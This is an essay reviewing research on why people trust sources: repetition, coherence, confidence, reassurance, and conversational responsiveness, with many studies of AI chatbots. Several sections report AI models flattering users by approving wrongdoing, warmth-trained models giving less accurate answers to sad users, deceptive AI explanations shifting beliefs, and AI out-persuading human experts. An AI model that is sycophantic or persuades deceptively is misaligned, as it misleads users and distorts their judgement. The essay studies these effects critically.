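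Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know the correct version. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed this in 2015 in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. They used false statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, and checked afterwards what each participant knew. Knowledge did lower the truth ratings overall, and people still mostly recognised the falsehoods as false.

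Later studies found limits to this effect. Nadia Brashier and colleagues reported in 2020 that it disappeared for claims that contradicted people's knowledge if they had judged the claims' accuracy when they first saw them. Knowing the answer seems to help when people consult what they know, but readers often do not. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, seem truer. A larger test by Doris Lacassagne and colleagues in 2022 did find an effect for such claims, but it was tiny.

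Trusting a familiar claim is sometimes reasonable, since people may have heard it many times because many others have found it to be true. But one person repeating the claim can make it feel about as familiar.

### Agreement counts only between independent sources

Philosophers have long argued over whether coherence is evidence of truth. In 1946 C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. None of them deserves much trust alone, but their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the story were false, so the story is probably true.

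Probability theory shows how much it helps. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9. A source reports that it is true, and such a report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report multiplies the odds by 4:

1:9 × 4 = 4:9, or a probability of 31%

If a second, independent source of the same quality reports the same thing, the odds multiply by 4 again:

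4:9 × 4 = 16:9, or a probability of 64%

Now suppose instead that the first source repeats itself. It would have done so whether the claim was true or false, so each repetition multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 31%. A third independent source, by contrast, would raise the probability to 88%.

Most real sources fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Suppose each source confirms a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, which gives the same ratio of 4. The second source copies the first with some probability and otherwise judges independently. The table shows the chance that the claim is true when both sources confirm it.

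| Chance that the second source copies the first | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 31% |

If the second source copies the first half the time, its agreement loses nearly three quarters of its value as evidence. Witnesses who share a taxi after a line-up, as they did in the Jill Dando case, may still sound independent in court.

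Agreement is also stronger evidence when the detail is specific. Two witnesses who both say that a car was dark could easily have made the same mistake, because there are few possible answers. If both give the same number plate, they are almost certainly right, or one of them heard it from the other.

Bovens and Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and Erik Olsson in *Against Coherence* (2005) set out two conditions that the argument from coherence to truth needs. The sources must be independent, and each must be at least slightly more likely to report a claim if it is true. If reports are just as likely either way, each one leaves the odds unchanged, and even a hundred witnesses in perfect agreement provide no evidence. Both books also prove that, even when both conditions hold, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable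 one, with everything else equal.

People can usually make an account more coherent by inventing something, but the addition can make the account as a whole less likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield showed this in 1994 with a detective story. Some witnesses say they saw Mr Dunnit fire the gun, and others say they saw him 200 miles away. The detective's beliefs about the case become much more coherent if she adds the belief that Dunnit has an identical twin. They also become less likely to all be true, because she now has one more belief that could be wrong.

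Staffan Angere replied to these proofs in *Coherence as a Heuristic* (2008), arguing that coherence can still indicate what is probable even though it is fallible. That is a fair defence of using coherence as a cue, but independent sources are still needed.

The reasons in a single speaker's account are not independent of each other. If Tom gives five reasons that fit together, they are not equivalent to reports from five separate witnesses, because he chose them all and could leave out any that didn't fit. The same is true of a language model's explanation. The model writes a few characters at a time, choosing what fits the text so far, so an explanation that follows a wrong answer will tend to support it.

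Asking a model the same question again does not provide independent confirmation of its answer. In interviews with 16 ChatGPT users, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), some said they had grown more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024, however, that a model is more likely to be making up its answers to a question when they differ in meaning from one attempt to the next. A consistent answer is therefore less likely to be made up, but a model that has learned a mistake will repeat it every time.

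Different chatbots are not fully independent either, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### How people respond to AI explanations

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of adding an explanation to an AI system's answer. In August 2024 they gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an AI system called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, though participants didn't know that. It gave some answers without explanation and others with a paragraph of supporting detail written by ChatGPT.

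With a bare answer, people agreed with Theta 67% of the time when it was right and 78% when it was wrong. With an explanation, the figures were 78% and 83%. Explanations therefore raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and so did little to help people tell which was which. They also made people less curious. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it explained itself. (The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Links to sources, which they also tested, lowered agreement with wrong answers.)

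*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a task with more realistic stakes. It asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations made people follow the predictions more, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and did not make people's decisions more accurate. GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three style instructions in 111 of 116 cases, so readers could infer almost nothing about a prediction from how persuasive its explanation was.

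Explanations can also make a deliberate falsehood more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system and then revise their ratings if they wished. For news headlines, a wrong label from the AI raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation to the wrong label raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.3 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.7. People who said they knew more about a topic were no better protected, and they believed false headlines slightly more when given deceptive explanations.

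#### Whether people notice incoherence

In all three studies that used flawed explanations, some people noticed the flaws. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 83% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70% when it was not.

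Despite the drop, most people still accepted an answer that the text beneath it contradicted, in a paragraph of under 180 words. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Danry and colleagues compared logically valid explanations, which would prove the label right if they were true, with invalid ones, which would not. For false headlines, invalid explanations produced less belief than valid ones (regression coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant (−0.31, p = 0.13). Taken at face value, the second estimate goes against the idea that bad logic protects people, since lower belief in a true headline means that the deception worked better. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary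 of the experiment, describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline, so readers may have noticed that they were off the point rather than spotted faulty logic. GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones, wrote the explanations.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 663 British participants judged an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 as promised or to a stranger online for $300. They then chatted with an AI system that recommended the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. One group read sensible reasons for the recommendation, a second read a neutral summary of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third read absurd reasons, including that laptops have feelings and that aliens might reward a shrewd sale.

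The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the recommendation on a 100-point scale, but the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. The neutral summary moved people about 7 points towards the recommendation. The sensible reasons were not detectably more persuasive than the summary, even though people rated them as better. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, rather than weighing the reasons for themselves.

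In an earlier experiment, the AI system was set up to give some participants useless advice first, such as suggesting interpretive dance for a problem with lazy teammates. Those participants trusted it much less, but its later, sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma influenced them as much as it influenced people who had seen only good advice. The coherence of the advice seems to have mattered more than the system's record.

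The result about reasons could also arise because the case for taking an extra $100 is obvious, so people who read only the summary could supply the reasons themselves. They usually can't do this on a factual question, which may be why explanations did add something in the other experiments. The difference may also be due to length. Landes and colleagues made all three kinds of advice about equally long, whereas Kim, Danry and their colleagues compared a paragraph with a single sentence. Nobody can say how much of the effect comes from the explanation's content until someone repeats the factual experiments with filler text of the same length.

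#### What a consistent explanation is worth

Kim and colleagues' materials allow a rough estimate of how much a reader can learn from consistency. They had ChatGPT defend the right answer and the wrong answer to each of twelve questions. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, but three of the twelve for wrong answers did. So a contradiction was strong evidence that the answer was wrong. It always shows that at least one statement is false, but that statement may be a careless detail in an explanation of a correct answer.

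Finding no contradiction was much weaker evidence. All of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones came with consistent explanations, so a consistent explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/0.75, or 1.33. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 57%. Twenty-four short explanations are a small sample, and the exact multiplier will vary between models. But it will fall as models get better at avoiding contradictions without always being right. If only one in twenty explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, a careful reader who found none should move from 50% to 51%.

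## Reassurance: the effects of confidence and comfort

Reassurance means signals that reduce doubt or distress. A source can reassure by sounding certain, or by comforting or approving of the person who asks. Suppose Mira is driving to catch a ferry and fears she has left too late. She phones Tom, who might give any of these replies.

| Tom's reply | Sounds certain | Comforts or approves |
|---|---|---|
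| "It's 140 km. You're going to miss it." | yes | no |
| "I've no idea how far it is, but anyone would worry, and you always plan well." | no | yes |
| "Relax, it's 100 km, exactly as you thought." | yes | yes |

A source can offer confidence or comfort without the other, and the two mislead for different reasons. Tom may sound surer than his knowledge justifies, or he may tell Mira what she hopes to hear.

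### When confidence is an honest signal

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that someone who sounds sure is probably right. Jonathan Thomas and Ruth McFadyen proposed it in 1995 using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people do. The rule works if people sound surer when they know more and listeners believe the surer speaker.

Suppose Mira and Tom are sharing a car and come to a fork. Mira is 55% sure that the left road is shorter, and Tom is 90% sure that the right one is. If both are as accurate as they claim and have separate information, the odds that Tom is right are

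(90 × 45) : (10 × 55), or a probability of 88%

Mira should follow him, even if he can't explain why he is so sure. Tom has no reason to exaggerate, because he is in the car too. If he were only 52% sure, the same calculation would give 47%, so exaggerating would make them slightly more likely to take the longer road, which would delay Tom too.

That restraint disappears when a speaker gains from being believed whether or not he is right. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years. He may know far more than the customer, but he would sound just as sure about a bad car. An honest speaker's confidence can also mislead if he misjudges how much he knows.

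Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students who stood to gain from the same outcome but had different information. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each had a police composite picture that their partner couldn't see. One partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none of them. After talking for up to two minutes, each student chose a face. Partners earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they chose differently.

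In a pilot study, people working alone with the poor pictures chose the right face 7% of the time. Students with the poor pictures chose it 60% of the time after talking to a partner with a good picture. Talking slightly hurt the partners with good pictures, who were right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people who worked alone with good pictures in the pilot.

In the second experiment, 82 students compared the sizes of simple shapes, which gives people little to argue about. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials and the other partner on 8%. In the third, with 78 students, results were similar whether pairs talked face to face or typed messages from separate rooms.

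The researchers varied the students' evidence rather than how confident they sounded, so the experiments cannot show that confidence itself persuaded anyone. The students who discussed faces also described ears and eyebrows to each other, which is a kind of argument. Because the payments rewarded agreement even on a wrong answer, a student with poor evidence had good reason to give way.

In the third experiment, the pairs who typed messages rarely discussed how sure they were. Across all pairs, typing or face to face, the better-informed partner proposed an answer first on 73% of trials. Students who proposed first more often also prevailed more often, even with poor evidence. Among students with poor evidence, those with more dominant personalities also prevailed more often. Speed is a fair sign of knowledge between two people with the same interests. But a chatbot usually starts answering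 within seconds whether it is right or wrong, and if someone asks before thinking, the chatbot's answer always comes first.

### What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors believed confident witnesses more until they learned that a witness had made an error. The error did more damage to witnesses who had been sure of the mistaken detail than to those who had expressed doubt about it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible. In a 2008 follow-up, people choosing between two opposing witnesses to a car accident preferred the one whose confidence had matched her accuracy.

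So people presume that confidence is a good sign and revise that view if they see evidence against it. But the way a speaker shows confidence also matters. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people judged possible advisors and collaborators before and after learning how well these candidates had performed. Overconfident candidates who had put their confidence into words ended up with a worse reputation than cautious ones, while those who had shown it only through their manner kept a better one.

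Participants in all of these experiments received proof of the error, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure film or a quarrel with a sister may never get any.

### Confidence that people read into machines

Many AI systems don't indicate how sure they are, so people have to guess. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on how people make these guesses. In the first, 113 people watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident the agent seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. Everyone watched both "another participant" and a "robot", and the researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, from records of real people.

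Participants judged confidence sensibly in many respects. They rated the agent as more confident when it answered quickly and when it was right, and they rated it as more confident on easier trials only if its answer was correct. But they also thought the robot was more confident than the person.

| Experiment | Participants | What they watched | Confidence of the person | Confidence of the machine |
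|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Finding a faint pattern, at human speeds | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 109 | The same, with fast and regular responses | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 56 | The same as 2, with a "computer algorithm" and no picture of either agent | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 59 | Choosing which of two countries has the larger or smaller population | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| 6 | 60 | Naming the emotion on a face | 70.3 | 69.9 |

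The gap shrank to 4 points for general knowledge, and there was no significant difference for emotions. In the emotion task, participants thought that whichever they watched second, the person or the algorithm, was more confident. Some said afterwards that the other person's choices had surprised them, so seeing human errors may have made the algorithm look better.

Experiment 7 tested whether the effect comes from beliefs about accuracy. Fifty-seven people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but people still rated the previously better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). It was reasonable to expect this from the algorithms' track records. A similar expectation may also have been reasonable in the first three experiments, because computers are often better than people at detecting faint patterns.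 But people were too slow to correct their expectation when the evidence didn't support it. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed as they watched, but did not close.

Experiment 5 had 52 participants, who chose an answer, saw advice from a person or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched on about 30% of trials, and Colombatto and Fleming report that they switched more often for the algorithm. The size of this effect is unclear. If the averages reported for the two advisors, 1.87 and 0.45, are log-odds, the usual output of the kind of model used in the study, they would correspond to switching rates of 87% and 61%, both well above the overall rate of 30%.

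Participants also rated the machine as more trustworthy and competent than the person in all five experiments that compared them on tasks with right answers. None of the machines was a chatbot, and the researchers registered their plans between December 2022 and September 2024, so the experiments may not reflect how people see current assistants. The agents also never indicated how sure they were, whereas a language model's wording does so in almost every sentence.

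The confidence an AI system expresses can spread to its users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the system's expressed confidence. Their confidence stayed high after the system was removed, and feedback on their accuracy only partly corrected it.

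### Approval from a chatbot

Comfort often takes the form of agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer, and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree both times. Because it would have agreed in either case, its agreement is no evidence about the length of films and should leave the user's odds unchanged, just as hearing a source repeat itself should.

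Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approve of what their users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved of the author's behaviour in 51% of them. They also approved of 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. (Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans" overall, which seems to mean 49 percentage points.)

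Given these figures, a user can learn only a limited amount from a model's approval. Even if a model approved of everyone who was in the right, its approval would multiply the odds that a user was in the right by only 1/0.51, or 1.96. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that they had behaved well should then raise their estimate to 66%.

The same researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the wrongdoer in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were at fault. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

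| Study | Participants | What else varied | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| 2b | 801 | Reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 800 | Nothing (live chat) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Yet people rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher, reported 6 to 9% more trust in the model that gave them, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

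Neither a reply's warm tone nor its label as human or AI changed how people judged their own behaviour, although they trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that telling people a reply comes from an AI system would not protect them.

The experiments compare approval with criticism and include no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is unclear, then, how much of the gap comes from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. In the live chats nobody had judged who was at fault, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers also measured intentions straight after a single conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised. Even so, in the imagined conflicts, approval clearly moved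 people away from the verdict that outsiders had reached.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results for politics, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants stated their position and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot assigned at random (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). A brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

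In a preprint released before peer review, Rathje and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the facts a chatbot presented from the effect of its approval of the user. A one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme and certain, while their enjoyment came from the approval. This suggests that approval mainly affects whether people like a chatbot and come back to it, and that selective information does more to change their beliefs.

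### What training for warmth does to accuracy

A warm tone made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but training a model to sound warm may also change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations with chatbots in a warmer style, keeping the content the same, and trained each model further on the rewritten replies. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions with checkable answers. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

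The original models made errors on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9 points). The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness to the question, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract's figure of "10 to 30 percentage points" is well above the 7.4-point average and probably describes the worse cases.

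According to the summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's page for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but one trained to be warm might call coughing "an interesting response" and go on to discuss it.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before this training, and they were consistently more accurate than the warm models. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

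The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show that anyone believed the wrong answers. The models were all released in 2024, and developers may since have found ways to train warmth without losing accuracy. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of treating warmth as a sign of reliability. Sad users are the most likely to want a kind reply, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users sounded sad. Anxious people may also rely more on advice, although that finding needs independent replication.

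### Whether people prefer reassurance to accuracy

Even someone who cares only about the truth may prefer a source that agrees with them, so these experiments don't necessarily show that people would rather have comfort than the truth. Suppose Mira is 80% sure that a claim is true. She thinks a new source is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. An expert would agree with her 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a guesser 50% of the time. If the source agrees, the chance that it is an expert rises from 50% to 60%, and if it disagrees, the chance falls to 34%.

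Mira's reasoning is sound as long as the source's answer does not depend on hers. A sycophantic chatbot's answer does, and many users seem not to allow for that. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the approving models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and approval influenced people more when they thought its source was objective. This looks more like misjudging accuracy than not caring about it. Enjoyment also plays some part, since Rathje and colleagues traced it to the chatbot's approval.

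*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When they had to choose between advisors, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. People therefore do not simply want certainty, and an advisor can be confident while putting the chance of an event at 70%.

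Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found much the same for public statistics in 2020. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, they presented figures such as unemployment with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vaguer wording, such as saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, reduced trust more.

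The evidence on AI systems is thinner. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers.

A preference for reassurance is therefore strongest when people can't see that the reassuring source is wrong. Tenney's mock jurors trusted the confident witness less once they knew she had made a mistake. In the sycophancy experiments, the people who chose an agreeable chatbot were discussing politics or their own quarrels, and nothing in the conversation showed them that the chatbot was wrong.

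## Responsiveness: the effect of a source that answers back

A road atlas may be right about the distance between two towns, but unlike Tom, it can't reply when Mira objects that it leaves out the new bypass. A source is responsive when its replies depend on what the person said and address their case. Experiments on responsiveness often mix together three different things.

Suppose Mira tells Tom that she guessed 100 km because of a road sign she remembers. Tom points out that the sign gives the distance to the county boundary. That reply depends on what she said. Because she runs, he could also tailor his answer to her by saying that 140 km is a little more than three marathons. Or he could say that the sign would have fooled anyone, and Mira might feel understood although she has learned nothing about the road. Dependence and tailoring are features of a reply, whereas feeling understood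 is a reaction to it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes feeling heard as a sense that the listener understands the speaker and often shares the speaker's emotions.

A reply that depends on what Mira said can be better evidence as well as more persuasive. Her only reason for guessing 100 km was the sign, so a remark about the sign bears on her belief more than a general remark about winding roads. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise notes that a dialogue, unlike a static fact-check, can respond to the specific reasons people give.

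Questioning a source is also a sensible way to find out whether it knows anything. Suppose that someone who knows the roads can answer a follow-up question in detail 90% of the time, and a bluffer only 50% of the time. If Tom answers three in a row, and each answer is independent of the others, the odds shift in his favour by

0.9³ : 0.5³ = 0.729 : 0.125

If Mira first thought he was equally likely to be competent or bluffing, she should now be 85% sure he is competent. The test works poorly on a language model, which will give a detailed answer to almost any question, correct or not. Both figures are then close to 100%, so she learns almost nothing from three good-sounding answers.

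### ELIZA and polite computer users

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns patients' remarks back into questions. The program searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them, so someone who typed "I am unhappy" might get back "How long have you been unhappy?" ELIZA had no information about unhappiness or anything else. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room soon after she began typing to it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people may confide in a program simply because its replies depend on what they typed.

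Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers without meaning to. In one supporting experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more kindly when they answered on that same computer than on a different computer or on paper, as if out of politeness. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer treat desktop computers this way. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology, which for now could include chatbots.

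### What conversation adds to a written message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), from an earlier project that Hackenburg led, compared British adults who talked with a language model arguing for a political position with others who read a 200-word persuasive message. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points more than the message with GPT-4o (a 41% larger shift) and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% larger). These figures imply a shift of about 7 points from reading and a little over 10 from talking. The whole project covered almost 77,000 people, 19 models and over 700 political issues, according to the London School of Economics summary *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*.

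The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answering back, because people who talked to the model probably also read far more text. Their conversations averaged seven turns over nine minutes. In the researchers' later experiments, an AI reply averaged 294 words, so six replies came to nearly 1,800. If the 2025 replies were only half as long, the conversation group read about five times as much as the group that read a single message.

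In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separated the effects of some of these ingredients. Their earlier work had shown that a conversation with an AI system can substantially reduce belief in a conspiracy theory, and here they removed possible causes of this effect one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it, and rated how sure they were from 0 to 100. They rated their certainty again after the AI replied.

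In the second experiment, 336 people had a conversation with the AI about their theory, 364 received a single message, and 203 talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief still fell when the single message replaced the conversation, so the AI didn't need repeated exchanges to change people's minds. The message was still responsive, since it was tailored to each person after they had described their theory. This may be why it did so well, while a 200-word political message did clearly worse than a conversation. The two projects also differ in subject. Most conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can contradict, whereas views on a policy proposal also depend on what people value.

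The first experiment, with 1,290 people, kept the conversation but varied its framing and the AI's instructions. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. For other groups, they instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, or to halve the length of its replies. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect. Instructing the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning did substantially reduce it, even though the AI still told people that their theory was false.

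The experiments behind these null results could easily have missed a change that cut the effect by a quarter. The researchers had calculated that 150 people in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved it, but these groups had between 127 and 137. All the conversations were also tailored to what the participant had written, so the experiments can't show how much worse a generic rebuttal would have done.

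### AI systems against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people with strong incentives could persuade as well as an AI system. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI system. In the first three experiments, the researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade mainly by giving information, because earlier work had found this most effective.

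The human persuaders came from several groups, the weakest of which was ordinary online survey workers. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each skilled group could win up to £1,000.

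| Persuaders | Number of people | Shift in opinion beyond the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from a slightly different calculation, which compares each group with the AI systems in its own experiment. By that calculation, the uncoached debaters had trailed the AI systems by 6.0 points. The researchers also made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems.

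The debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

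#### When the AI had to write like a person

In the same experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers also tested a slowed version of the AI, which took 92 seconds and averaged 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

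This shows that the AI's lead depended on speed, length or both, but not which, because the researchers changed the two together. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the slowed one about 350 (words per reply multiplied by the number of turns). Cutting the text by more than 80% therefore removed only about 30% of the persuasion, so the result doesn't show that volume explains most of the AI's persuasive effect.

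Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims matters most. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If the number of claims explained the whole 4.2-point gap between the two AIs, each doubling would add about 2.6 points, since going from 12 to 37 is a little over one and a half doublings.

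The coached debaters fit this pattern less well. Their 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, so they must have been making only four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better, though at 2.6 points per doubling it should have been more than 3 points more persuasive. Something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters, perhaps better-chosen arguments or a more natural manner. The researchers' model weakly supports this. With the slowed AI included, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than machines that made the same number of claims, although this could be chance (p = 0.07).

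#### The donation test

People can change a rating on a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

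People gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than a control group that had talked about something else. The canvassers' figure is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence), so the estimate that the AI was three times as effective is rough. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either conversation.

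The canvassers were at a considerable disadvantage. They were experienced in fundraising, but here they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text or start composing a reply while the other person was writing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that human persuaders may do better in speech or with someone who already knows and trusts them. They also note that real campaigns would struggle to get people to spend 14 minutes in a text conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise doubts that success in experiments will easily carry over to real-world influence.

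### Arguing less with a machine

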